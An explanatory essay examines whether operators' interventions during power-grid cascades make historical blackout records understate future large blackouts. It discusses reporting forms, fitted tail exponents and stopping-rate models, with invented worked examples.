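# Human intervention and the limits of historical outage records

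## Blackouts, control rooms and the claim about hidden human limits

A blackout is a loss of electricity supply over an area. Most are small, such as when a car hits a pole or a crew cuts a cable and a few streets lose power. Very few cover whole regions, and those generally grow by cascade, in which each failure puts more load or stress on the rest of the grid and causes further failures. Records of past blackouts give the size of each one, usually as the number of customers who lost power or the megawatts (MW) of unmet demand. Researchers use these records to estimate how often very large blackouts will occur.

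One objection to this use of the records is that human operators may have limited the size of past blackouts. Control-room operators have the authority to switch equipment, change the output of power stations or disconnect customers, and they sometimes intervened as the recorded blackouts grew. If they kept many events small, and if software now takes over their work, future blackouts may be larger than the recorded ones. The same worry applies to telephone and computer networks, where engineers also find and isolate faults by hand.

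### Why one failed line overloads others

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power stations must produce it at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe, shows whether generation matches demand. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, because the generators slow down, and rises when generation exceeds demand. Automatic controls at the power stations correct small mismatches within seconds, and control-centre computers and staff make further corrections over minutes.

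Operators have much less control over the route that power takes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that alternating current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (their total opposition to the current), and that devices that could steer it cost too much for general use. So when a line drops out, the power it carried moves at once to neighboring lines, which heat up, expand and sag. If one sags into a tree, it short-circuits and drops out too, and its load shifts to other lines.

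Grid companies guard against this with a rule called N-1, which requires operators to run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, the North American policy of the time gave them at most 30 minutes to restore that margin. Henneaux, Labeau and colleagues (2016) point out that a single failure cannot quickly collapse a grid that meets the rule, though it can start a slow heating that makes further failures more likely.

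Past blackouts tend to have two phases. *Two-level blackout probabilistic risk analysis*, by Henneaux, Faghihi and colleagues, describes them as a slow thermal cascade and a fast cascade triggered by electrical instability. Failures in the slow phase come minutes or hours apart, which leaves people time to act, but in the fast phase they come within seconds or a few minutes of each other, too quickly for people to intervene.

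### What operators see, and what relays do without them

Sensors send the control room a new set of flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds. Nobody can follow all of it, so software raises an alarm when a device changes state or a measurement passes a limit. Other software works through "what if" cases and warns that the loss of one line would overload another by some percentage. The operator uses all this to build what engineers call situational awareness, a correct picture of the system's present state and of what is about to happen. An operator who does not know that the alarm system has stopped will take the lack of alarms to mean that all is well.

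The usual way to relieve an overheated line is to raise the output of some power stations and lower that of others. This takes time, and *Controlled Tripping of Overheated Lines Mitigates Power Outages* (2011) treats it as unavailable between a line's overload and its disconnection, because operators typically do it only every 15 minutes to an hour. The paper instead looks at switching out chosen lines, one at a time, so that the flows spread better over the rest. The last resort is manual load shedding, in which an operator orders some customers disconnected to save the rest of the system. Few operators want to give that order, and the Task Force recommended that the law protect those who shed load under approved guidelines from liability or retaliation.

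Protection relays work without the control room. A relay measures local electrical quantities and disconnects equipment by a preset rule, in less than a tenth of a second for a nearby fault. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current, and a low result indicates a short circuit. It applies this test in three zones: most of its own line with no delay, the whole line and slightly beyond with a short delay, and a much longer reach with a longer delay as a backup. A heavy overload with sagging voltage gives the same low result as a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnects a sound line when its capacity is most needed.

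Other relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers when frequency or voltage falls below a set value, which is called load shedding. Underfrequency relays typically act after about 0.2 seconds, and undervoltage relays typically act after more than 3 seconds to avoid false trips. Relays can therefore spread a cascade or end one, depending on which act first.

### An invented cascade

A hypothetical region uses 6,000 MW. Its own power stations supply 3,600 MW, and four identical lines bring in the other 2,400 MW, or 600 MW each. Each line can carry 750 MW indefinitely and 850 MW in an emergency. At 14:00 a tree disables one line. The other three now carry 800 MW each, which is above their continuous limit but within their emergency limit. The slow phase has begun, although nobody has lost power.

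Losing a second line would put 1,200 MW on each of the last two. To prepare, the operators must cut imports to 1,700 MW, so they start a 400 MW standby plant and disconnect customers using 300 MW by hand. At 14:30 a second line sags into a tree, but the last two hold at 850 MW each, and the record shows a 300 MW outage.

Suppose instead that the alarms have failed and the operators do nothing. At 14:30 the second line fails, the load on each of the last two jumps to 1,200 MW, and their relays disconnect both within seconds, which starts the fast phase. The region is now isolated, with 3,600 MW of generation for 6,000 MW of demand. Frequency drops, and automatic load shedding cuts off customers in blocks until demand has fallen by 2,400 MW. The record shows 2,400 MW if that works and 6,000 MW if swings in power and voltage trip the generators first, so the same tree can lead to any of the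 three entries.

### The claim in four premises

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so very large events are far more common than they would be under an exponential or normal distribution. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) cites an analysis that found this pattern in more than 400 US blackouts from 1984 to 1999. Researchers usually write such a tail as P(size > *s*) ∝ *s*^(−*a*), where a smaller exponent *a* means more very large events. With *a* = 1, chosen here only for easy arithmetic, blackouts above 3,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 300 MW. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 300 MW, they would be about 8,000 times rarer than those above 300 MW. A small error in the fitted tail therefore matters a good deal when planning for the largest blackouts.

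The argument that the historical tail has such an error runs as follows.

1. People limited the recorded sizes, because operators stopped some cascades that would otherwise have grown.
2. The records do not mark where this happened, so a tail fitted to them assumes that the same human response will be there next time.
3. Automation removes or weakens that response.
4. Nothing else supplies an equal limit.

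The tail of the historical outage record would then understate future failures. Different writers make different parts of this argument, and some parts are better supported than others.

Many who study operations think that people hold cascades back. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook described human practitioners as the adaptable element of complex systems, who keep adjusting the work so that small failures stay small. The Task Force similarly explained that large blackouts are rare because most trouble starts small and local, and operators who return the system to N-1 readiness within 30 minutes can usually contain it. This is engineering judgement, without a count of the cascades that operators stopped.

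Some evidence suggests that people often have time to intervene. According to slides from NASPI (2016), a North American initiative on synchronised grid measurement, over half of blackouts involved many cascading elements and were "slow". In *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016), simulated cascades that stayed small usually ended in fewer than 8 steps, while those that grew into large blackouts lasted up to about 40 steps when the lines had plenty of spare capacity. Customers lost almost no power during the first few steps. The paper calls this the latent period and suggests that intervention might still work then. Its steps are rounds of line failures with no fixed duration, so the result doesn't show whether a person could act quickly enough. The slow blackouts on record are also, by definition, ones that nobody prevented.

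The invented region illustrates the second premise, because its 300 MW entry looks like any other 300 MW outage. If the operators had needed only the standby plant, there might be no entry at all, which is a different kind of gap and calls for a different correction. Models don't automatically fill these gaps either. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* says that most of them generate blackouts as technical failures that spread through space but take no time. Such models have no slow phase in which anyone could act. The paper argues that models should include the operator's "often imperfect" response.

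Automation can weaken the human response in several ways. The most obvious is that software makes the decision. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, to develop a controller designed to react quickly to stress and delay a blackout. Fast devices can also leave people less time to act. The Task Force found that long-reach backup relays did this in 2003 by speeding up the line trips. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Once a machine does the routine work, operators' skills fade from lack of use, but they still have to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

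The claim that nothing else supplies an equal limit has the least support. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) offers some. In what Perrow called tightly coupled systems, steps follow one another with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can contain it. If automation removes slack from a grid, the grid becomes more tightly coupled. But relays and physical limits also stop cascades, and anyone defending the claim has to show that these would act no sooner than people did.

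### The opposing view

The opposing argument is that people did not stop most of the largest outages on record, so those outages already show what happens when human intervention fails. Relays and the physics of the grid set their final size. Controls that act in seconds can intervene when people miss the chance, so the tail of the historical record should, if anything, overstate future failures.

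People were often too slow to stop blackouts. The Task Force used "cascade" only for the runaway stage, when many lines and generators trip over a widening area, and wrote that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started". The same report can therefore also credit operators with containing most problems early. Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, likewise hold that the roles of operators and automatic actions depend on how fast the blackout moves. Their method is meant to measure the effect of an ineffective human response in the early stages.

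People were also unreliable when they did have time to respond. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American body for grid reliability standards, lists factors that recur across large blackouts decades apart. These include operators who could not visualise events on their own system, poor communication, and too little training in recognising emergencies. Such operators may do nothing or switch the wrong equipment. On this view, the human response that shaped the records was patchy, and losing it matters less than the four premises imply.

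The Task Force attributed the end of the 2003 cascade to the damping of disturbances with distance, dense high-voltage networks that absorbed the swings, and the separation of areas that had enough generation of their own or enough automatic load shedding. It did not list human action. If that is typical, removing operators would leave the maximum blackout size about the same but could make large blackouts more frequent. In the invented region, events that operators would have held at 300 MW would grow to 2,400 or 6,000 MW, but none would exceed 6,000 MW. "The tail understates future failures" can mean that large blackouts will be more frequent than the record suggests or that the largest will be bigger, and there is better evidence for the first.

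Faster control could also make outages less frequent. Software that started the standby plant at 14:00, without waiting for anyone to notice an alarm, might limit the outage to a brief 300 MW cut or prevent it entirely. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a type of cascade in which each relay trip raises the voltage at other relays too quickly for slow controls to hold it down, but slowly enough for fast ones. An operator can do little against this type of cascade, and automation is the only defence available once the trips begin.

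Speed alone is not enough, however. *Adaptive Network Response to Line Failures in Power Systems* (2020) says that traditional automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to keep the grid in balance, does not enforce the limits of individual lines. After a failure, it can push some lines past their thermal limits and cause them to trip. The paper proposes a better-designed fast control. Supporters of the four premises would reply that somebody has to find such a flaw before it causes trouble, and that a person with time to look at the screen may catch one the designer missed. Meyur reports that failures in protective relays, the oldest devices on the grid that act at machine speed, contributed to more than 70% of major disturbances, and that unnecessary trips are more common than failures to trip.

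## What outage records measure and leave out

The second premise, that the records do not mark which blackouts people limited, is the easiest of the four to check. If the records did mark them, researchers could separate those events and correct for them. The North American records mark human action in several places, but rarely in a form researchers can use.

### What utilities have to report

Studies of North American blackouts draw on two main sources. One is NERC's series of disturbance reports, which most studies use from 1984 onward. The other is an emergency form, long known as OE-417, that utilities must send to the US government. The Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries* list the events reported on this form since 2000.

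The instructions for the current form, the Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, contain 27 criteria, and a utility must file if an event meets any of them. The main ones for blackouts are:

- an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of firm load (demand that the utility normally supplies without interruption) for 15 minutes or more, or 200 MW for smaller utilities;
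- deliberate shedding of at least 100 MW of firm load under an emergency policy;
- loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour.

The minimum size for recording a deliberate power cut, in megawatts, is a third of what is usually required for an uncontrolled loss, so deliberate cuts will be overrepresented among the smaller entries.

Some reporting criteria apply even when no customer loses power. Utilities must report public appeals to save electricity, system-wide voltage reductions of 3% or more, and the unexpected loss of three or more major facilities in one disturbance. They must also report damage to a facility that led them to act to avoid a wider emergency. So some cascades that stopped early are recorded. The Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* for 2021 lists a disturbance in Kleberg County, Texas, in which three or more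 facilities failed but only 6,102 customers and 13 MW of demand lost supply. The entry does not include the reason the disturbance spread no further.

Other stopped cascades meet none of these criteria and leave no record, as would have happened in the invented region if the standby plant had been enough. A real example is Winter Storm Fern, which Robb (2026), in testimony for NERC, called a near miss. Demand came close to record levels in the affected regions, but operators did not have to shed load. About a million people lost power through local distribution failures, which can appear in the record, but the main grid had no blackout to report, however close it came to one.

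The number of blackouts counted depends a good deal on the size threshold. According to a Texas A&M University lecture (2025), utilities reported 861 events to NERC from 1984 to 2006, but only about 300 met the size criteria of 300 MW or 50,000 customers.

### Different measures of size

The form has one line for the peak megawatts involved and another for the total number of customers affected. The start and end times give the duration. Some researchers prefer energy not served, which is roughly the megawatts lost multiplied by the duration in hours.

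When operators rotate an outage among districts, they can raise the customer count without raising the megawatt figure. The count includes everyone who lost power at any point, so it can exceed the number without power at the peak. In one Texas row from 2021, a loss of 4,966 MW affected 1.39 million customers, or about 280 per megawatt. At that ratio, the 300 MW cut in the invented region would affect 84,000 customers. If operators rotated the cut among three districts of that size, the count would triple to 252,000, while the megawatt figure would stay at 300.

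Many entries are also incomplete or wrong. Chinthavali and Tansakul (2024), in *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417*, blame the short deadlines, which require utilities to file before they know the full extent of an event. Some rows lack figures for megawatts or customers, and some have negative durations. A final report is due within 72 hours, but utilities don't have to revise it if a later investigation reveals more.

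### How heavy the fitted tail is

*Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) reported that US blackouts had occurred every 13 days on average over three decades. In 15 years of North American data, the distribution of blackout sizes *s* had a heavy power-law tail, *s*^(−*a*).

In *Large blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found strong statistical support for the same pattern in NERC's data for 1984 to 2006. Large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent over those years, and they were more common at peak hours, in late summer and in midwinter. Trends in these data call for some caution because, as Chinthavali and Tansakul point out, better reporting can look like a rise in the number of events.

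*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collects exponents from several countries. These exponents describe how often blackouts of a given size occur. Subtracting 1 gives the tail exponent *a*, which describes how often blackouts exceed a given size. The table below uses *a* throughout and adds the estimate from *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020).

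| Records | Measure of size | Tail exponent *a* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | various | 0.3 to 1.0 | Dobson and colleagues |
| North America | power | 1.0 | Dobson and colleagues |
| Sweden | energy | 0.6 | Dobson and colleagues |
| Norway | power | 0.7 | Dobson and colleagues |
| New Zealand | energy | 0.6 | Dobson and colleagues |
| China | energy | 0.8 | Dobson and colleagues |
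| China | power | 0.9 | Dobson and colleagues |
| United States, 2002–2018 | customers | 1.31 | Nesti and colleagues |

Blackouts affecting more than 5 million customers would be a quarter as common as those affecting more than 500,000 if *a* = 0.6, and a twentieth as common if *a* = 1.31. When *a* is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average size, so a few enormous events dominate the total. Blackouts on a real grid do have a maximum size, because they cannot exceed the whole system.

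The gap comes partly from the different measures of size and partly from the method. Nesti and colleagues say that a simple fit to all the data gives an exponent between 0 and 1, whereas methods that concentrate on the largest events give a higher one. They started with 1,341 records from the OE-417 form and used an algorithm to estimate where the power law begins. The estimate was 140,000 customers, which left 448 blackouts in the tail. The exponent for those blackouts was 1.31 ± 0.08, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law.

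The fit's starting point affects the argument about operators. The invented region's 300 MW outage, with its 84,000 customers, would fall below that point and so wouldn't influence the exponent. The fit would include the outage only if operators had failed to contain it and it had grown, or if they had rotated the power cut among enough customers. The fitted tail therefore mostly describes blackouts that people did not keep small. Without operators, more events would reach the tail, but the exponent would not necessarily change.

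The estimate by Nesti and colleagues uses data through 2018. The 2025 lecture from Texas A&M University still used the 1984–2006 figures and described them as dated, partly because researchers' access to the information had changed.

### Whether the tail depends on operators

Researchers disagree about why the tail is heavy, and each explanation leaves a different amount of room for human response.

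Dobson and colleagues attribute it to grids running near a critical point. Suppose that each failure causes λ further failures on average. If λ is below 1, every cascade eventually dies out, and if it is above 1, some keep growing until they run out of equipment to disable. At exactly 1, the critical point, the total number of failures follows a power law with *a* = 0.5. Slightly below it, the chance of *r* failures is roughly proportional to

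*r*^(−1.5) × e^(−*r*/*r*₀), where *r*₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ).

The power law then holds only up to about *r*₀ failures, and larger cascades become exponentially rare. For λ = 0.9, *r*₀ is about 190 failures, and for λ = 0.95 it is about 770. Operators who lower λ even slightly, by relieving overloaded lines before they fail, greatly reduce this cutoff. Losing those operators could have a large effect on the biggest cascades.

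Dobson and colleagues do not make that argument. They mention manual control and note that operators have fewer options when the grid is heavily loaded, but their formula has no separate term for either. Their theory gives the largest role to planners and engineers working over years. Growing demand and pressure to save money push the grid closer to its limits, blackouts prompt upgrades that move it away again, and the grid settles near the critical point. If that is right, the grid might eventually compensate for the loss of operators, because more blackouts would lead to more upgrades. The adjustment could take years, with more large blackouts in the meantime. Dobson and colleagues also found that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more frequent. By the same logic, operators who contain small blackouts may delay the upgrades that would prevent bigger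 ones.

Nesti and colleagues argue, more simply, that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. They fitted a power law to US city sizes and got an exponent of 1.37, close to the 1.31 for blackouts. In their model, line failures split the grid into islands, and an island with a large city and too little generation must cut demand. The largest city accounts for almost all of the shortfall. The shortfall equals the city's demand multiplied by the share of the grid's nodes outside the island and by a loading factor that reflects how close the lines run to their limits. For example, if a city of 2 million is on an island with six of the grid's ten nodes and the loading factor is 0.9, the blackout affects 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 million, or 720,000 people.

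If this account is correct, operators have little influence over the exponent. Nesti and colleagues write the tail as P(*S* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−*a*), where *S* is the size of a blackout, and argue that different load-shedding rules, generator limits or initial failures would change the constant *C* but not the exponent *a*. If operators currently halve *C*, removing them would double the frequency of blackouts at every large size. Blackouts affecting more than 5 million customers would still be a twentieth as common as those affecting more than 500,000. The historical record would understate the frequency of future blackouts by the same factor throughout the tail, and a researcher who knew that factor could correct the whole estimate.

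But the result applies only to responses that work in the same proportion at every scale, and human responses may not. Operators probably find it easier to contain a small disturbance than a large one. If so, removing them would change the shape of the tail as well as its height. The match between 1.31 and 1.37 is also only suggestive, since two distributions can have similar exponents for different reasons. The mathematics treats city sizes as random, but on a real grid they are fixed. The authors say that such a grid needs to be very large, with perhaps 10,000 nodes, before the power law appears. Their simulations of the German transmission grid, with fewer than 600 nodes, did not produce one, but they did support the mechanism. Between 90% and 98% of the simulated blackouts, depending on the loading factor, involved a single disconnection, whereas Dobson's account predicts many small steps.

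In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) question whether blackout sizes always follow a power law. In many of their simulations the distribution was bimodal, with cascades either very small or very large and almost none in between. The shape depended mainly on how much spare capacity the lines had, but also on whether overloaded lines failed one at a time or all together. In a model of the western US grid that met the N-1 rule, the largest cascades typically disabled about 6% of lines when overloaded lines failed one at a time and about 40% when they failed together.

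These simulations include no operators, but the two failure rules differ partly in timing. When lines fail one at a time, each failure changes the flows, and an overloaded line may recover before it trips. An operator uses the same interval to relieve the line deliberately. If the bimodal account is right, a power law fitted to many small blackouts is weak evidence about the rare large ones, whether or not operators intervene.

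How much the loss of operators would matter depends on which explanation is right. If the grid operates near a critical point, the loss could change the blackout size at which the tail drops off. If the tail comes from city sizes, it would mostly change how often large blackouts occur. The fitted exponents cannot show how large the effect would be, because none of the studies compares blackouts with and without a human response.

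### How the records show human action

To make that comparison, a researcher would need to know which blackouts people stopped, and how. Deliberate load shedding is the most visible human action in the record, but it is recorded as a loss of supply. A reporting rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists load shedding of over 100 MW as a cause of "Loss of Firm System Loads". A cut that saved the rest of the grid therefore adds to the outage count, but the larger loss it prevented is not recorded.

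The public OE-417 table has a separate alert criterion for firm load shedding, so a researcher can find most of these cuts. But the table splits the load shedding during the Texas emergency of February 2021 into 15 entries, some of them apparent duplicates. All 15 list the event type as "Severe Weather", which describes the trigger but not the decision to disconnect customers. A researcher who treats each entry as a separate blackout will count too many events and underestimate the size of the largest one.

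Data cleaning can remove evidence of human action. Nesti and colleagues dropped records with no customer count, which was reasonable because they measured blackout size by the number of customers affected. Their data end before the Texas emergency, but the same rule would remove 12 of the 15 rows for that event. If load-shedding entries elsewhere have similar gaps, studies that measure size this way will leave out many of the blackouts in which operators deliberately cut power to limit the damage.

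The form collects more than the public table contains. It has separate sections for the cause of an event, its impact and the action taken. The causes include "Operator Action(s)", for when operators disrupted service. The actions include "Shed Firm Load", which a utility ticks either when operators called for the shedding or when firm customers were disconnected during the emergency. The box therefore doesn't distinguish manual from automatic load shedding. It also doesn't show whether the action ended the cascade, came too late or made no difference.

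A written narrative could answer those questions, since utilities are instructed to describe the incident and what they did to resolve it. But the Department of Energy can withhold narratives that contain commercially sensitive or security information. The boxes for action taken are in the part of the form that the department generally treats as public, but the 2021 table has no column for them. Premise 2 is therefore largely true of the published tables but only partly true of the forms themselves. Releasing the action boxes would help researchers find incidents in which people may have intervened, but they would still have to establish what stopped each incident.

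Other collections have similar limits. The *Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, lists datasets on the availability of transmission lines, generators and demand response, and one on protection relays that operated incorrectly. None is about how cascades end. The trade magazine POWER sorted 15 major blackouts of 2025 by how they began, using categories such as equipment damage, control-system malfunction and extreme weather.

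None of these sources has a usable code for what stopped a cascade. Chinthavali and Tansakul recommend a longer archival report, due weeks after the event, in which utilities would correct their first figures and share what they learned. If the report included the time of each intervention and what happened next, researchers could begin to separate the blackouts that people stopped from those that relays or physical limits stopped. For now, researchers have to work from detailed investigations of individual events, and the Department describes its own special investigations as infrequent.

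## How an intervention changes a distribution of sizes

Even if investigators worked out which blackouts people had stopped, a researcher who wanted to correct the tail would still need to know how stopping them changed the data. "Truncation" has a narrow meaning in statistics and seldom describes what operators do.

### Truncation, censoring, thinning and early stopping

In an invented example, five incidents would cut off 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 6,000 MW if nobody intervened. Four things could happen to them before the record is made.

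| | What happens | What the record shows (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The archive leaves out every event above 1,000 MW | 200, 400, 800 |
| Censoring | The archive gives no exact figure above 1,000 MW | 200, 400, 800, "over 1,000", "over 1,000" |
| Thinning | Operators end the 1,600 MW incident before it is large enough to report | 200, 400, 800, 6,000 |
| Early stopping | Operators halt the 6,000 MW incident at 700 MW | 200, 400, 700, 800, 1,600 |

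Truncation leaves out all events beyond a limit, and the remaining data don't show how many are missing. A reporting threshold truncates the record from below. Truncation from above would leave out the largest blackouts, but these are in the record. *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) cites a 1996 cascade in northwestern America that disconnected 30,390 MW and the 2003 blackout, which disconnected 61,800 MW.

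Researchers also use truncated distributions to set a maximum size. *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution* (Cumming, 1999) found that an unbounded fit to wildfires in Alberta would seriously over-predict large fires in simulations, and that a truncated distribution could model fires with an upper bound on size. An operator who halts one cascade at 700 MW does not set a maximum size for cascades, because the same operator may fail to stop the next one.

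Censored events appear in the data, but researchers know only that their full size exceeds some value. Medical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the trial ends. Statisticians have standard methods for handling such data, provided they know which observations are censored.

Thinning removes whole incidents. If operators stop nine incidents in ten, regardless of how large each would have become, the record contains a tenth as many events of every size and the tail exponent stays the same. If they mostly stop incidents that would have stayed small anyway, the record loses fewer large events than small ones. Thinning affects logs of line failures less than it affects blackout records. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019), for example, counts a single line failure as a cascade even if it spread no further,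 so successful protection appears in the statistics. But when operators relieve a line before it trips, the logs contain no record of that either.

When operators stop a cascade early, the event enters the record at a smaller size than it would otherwise have reached. A 700 MW entry correctly measures what happened, but it is a censored measure of what would have happened without the operators, which is at least 700 MW. Nothing marks the entry as censored, so a researcher who doesn't know that operators intervened will assume that the cascade ran its full course.

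The claim about hidden human limits therefore requires thinning or early stopping, but not truncation. Thinning alone is enough if the claim is only that large blackouts will become more frequent. Arguing that the fitted exponent is also wrong generally requires early stopping of cascades that were already large enough to count in the tail.

### Why random stopping produces a power law

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a cascade starts at size *S*₀ and grows at a constant proportional rate *g*, so that after time *t* its size is *S* = *S*₀e^(*gt*). Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *Branching Process Models for the Exponentially Increasing Portions of Cascading Failure Blackouts*, found stretches of real blackouts in which the running total of line trips was consistent with such growth.

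Now suppose the cascade has a constant chance *m* per minute of stopping, however long it has already lasted. The distribution of final sizes follows in three steps.

1. The chance that the cascade is still growing after time *t* is e^(−*mt*).
2. It reaches size *s* at time *t* = ln(*s*/*S*₀)/*g*.
3. It exceeds *s* only if it is still growing at that time. Substituting the time from step 2 into step 1 gives

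P(*S* > *s*) = (*s*/*S*₀)^(−*m*/*g*).

This is a power law with tail exponent *m*/*g*. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* calls the mechanism a combination of exponentials, because a cascade's size rises exponentially with time while the chance that it is still growing falls exponentially. Suppose cascades double in size every five minutes, and half of those still growing stop in each five-minute interval. Then each doubling of size halves the number of cascades that reach it, and the exponent is 1.

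Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, derived this result and proposed it as a common reason for power laws in nature. *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces the idea back to Willis and Yule, who applied it to the geographical distribution of plants and animals in 1922. This mechanism is a third possible source of the heavy tail in blackout sizes, besides a grid near its critical point and the sizes of cities. The derivation doesn't establish that blackouts work this way, but if they do, the exponent depends partly on whoever or whatever stops cascades.

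Suppose people stop cascades at rate *h*, and everything else (relays, spare capacity, the edges of the network) stops them at rate *a*. If the two act independently, the rates add, and the exponent is (*h* + *a*)/*g*. Without people, the exponent falls to *a*/*g*, so the tail becomes heavier. Only the combined exponent can be estimated from the recorded sizes, so separating *h* from *a* requires other data.

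### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Cascades start at 30 MW and double every 5 minutes, so their growth rate is *g* = 0.139 per minute. People stop them at a rate of *h* = 0.08 per minute, and everything else stops them at *a* = 0.10 per minute. On their own, people would take 12.5 minutes on average to stop a cascade, and everything else would take 10.

| Case | Total stopping rate per minute | Growth rate per minute | Tail exponent | Cascades that exceed 3,000 MW |
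|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 0.18 | 0.139 | 1.30 | 1 in 400 |
| Without people | 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.72 | 1 in 28 |
| Software replaces people | 0.60 | 0.139 | 4.3 | 1 in 450 million |
| Software replaces people, and growth is ten times faster | 0.60 | 1.39 | 0.43 | 1 in 7 |

Removing the operators makes cascades above 3,000 MW (100 times the starting size) about 14 times as likely. The factor is (*s*/*S*₀)^(*h*/*g*), so it grows with size, from about 4 at 300 MW to about 54 at 30,000 MW. In the city-size explanation, removing the operators would instead multiply the frequency of every large blackout by the same amount.

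The last two rows of the table have the same software, which stops cascades at 0.5 per minute, about six times the rate that people manage. If growth stays at its old pace, very large cascades almost disappear. If the automation also makes failures spread ten times faster, very large cascades become far more common than they were with people in charge. The two effects cancel when growth is about 3.3 times faster than before, because the total stopping rate also rises by a factor of 3.3, from 0.18 to 0.60. The weight of the tail depends on the ratio of stopping to growth, so we can't tell whether it gets lighter or heavier just from knowing that a machine reacts faster than a person.

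People can also change the ratio by slowing a cascade without ending it. Reed and Hughes analyse a version of the model in which units are lost as well as added, and the exponent becomes the stopping rate divided by the net growth rate. Reconnecting lines while others are still failing would slow a cascade in this way. If operators in the example halved a cascade's growth rate but never stopped one, the exponent would be 1.44, slightly better than the 1.30 they achieve by stopping cascades at a rate of 0.08 per minute.

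A reporting threshold divides the effect of human intervention into two parts, thinning and early stopping. If utilities report only losses above 300 MW, 5% of cascades reach the record with human intervention and 19% would without it, so thinning reduces the number of reported events by a factor of 3.8. Of the cascades that reach 300 MW, 5% go on to exceed 3,000 MW with intervention and 19% without, so early stopping contributes another factor of 3.8. Multiplying the two gives the overall factor of 14 for cascades above 3,000 MW. A researcher who corrected the exponent but kept the historical number of reported events would adjust by a factor of 3.8 instead of 14.

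### When the response takes a fixed time

With a constant rate *h*, an operator might act in the first minute or the fiftieth. Suppose instead that operators always take exactly *T* minutes to notice a cascade and end it. No cascade can then grow beyond *S*₀e^(*gT*). With the same growth rate as before and *T* = 30 minutes, a cascade can double six times, so it can reach at most 64 times its starting size, or 1,920 MW.

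The record would look quite different if operators stopped every cascade still running at 30 minutes, instead of stopping cascades at a constant rate. If everything else still stops cascades at 0.10 per minute, about 5% last the full 30 minutes, and these all end at 1,920 MW. Below that size the exponent is 0.72, the same as it would be without people. A researcher could therefore estimate the tail to expect without operators by extending the line fitted to the smaller events past the cap. The record has nothing above 1,920 MW, but it is still censored, because it includes all the cascades that would have grown larger.

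Faster growth can remove the limit that human intervention places on cascade size. If cascades double every 30 seconds, they have time to double 60 times in the 30 minutes people take to respond, which is more than any grid could contain. Software that always responds in one minute would limit the same cascades to four times their starting size.

Real growth is irregular, so the cap wouldn't be perfectly sharp. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) compares the two kinds of stopping for randomly fluctuating growth. Stopping at exponentially distributed times gives a power-law tail, while stopping at a fixed time gives a lognormal distribution, whose tail has no absolute limit but falls off faster than any power law. Consistent human response times would therefore tend to hide a heavy tail, and erratic ones could help create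 it.

### Counting failures instead of minutes

The stopped-growth model describes a cascade over time, while branching processes, the models behind the critical-point explanation, describe it in stages. λ is again the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If a disturbance causes θ initial failures and λ is below 1, the cascade averages θ/(1 − λ) failures in total (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004, *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*). That is 5 failures for every initial failure when λ = 0.8, and 20 when λ = 0.95.

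Suppose a grid's λ would be 1.1 without operators, and they prevent one follow-on failure in five. λ is then 0.88, every cascade dies out, and the average cascade has about 8 failures. Without the operators, about 18% of cascades would never die out if the number of follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, which is the usual assumption for many small independent chances.

Reed and Hughes connect the two models by taking a branching process with λ above 1 and adding a fixed chance *p* that the whole cascade halts after each stage. The size of the last stage then has a tail exponent of ln(1/(1 − *p*))/ln λ. As before, this is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, but measured per stage instead of per minute.

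### The limit set by the system itself

Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2017), in *Robustness of power-law behavior in cascading line failure models*, calculated how the size of the grid limits the tail for a simplified network of *N* lines at its critical point. The chance of at least *k* failures is roughly proportional to

*k*^(−0.5) × √(1 − *k*/*N*).

The square root accounts for the network's finite size. It lowers the chance by about 10% when *k* is 20% of the network and by about 30% when *k* is half the network. The reduction becomes severe only as *k* approaches *N*, so an ordinary power law describes most of the range well.

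If cascades on the grid in the worked example can reach at most 30,000 MW, removing human intervention doesn't change that maximum. But it raises the share of cascades that reach the maximum from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 146, and the average final size from about 120 MW to 660 MW. Most of the increase in the average comes from the rare cascades that grow very large.

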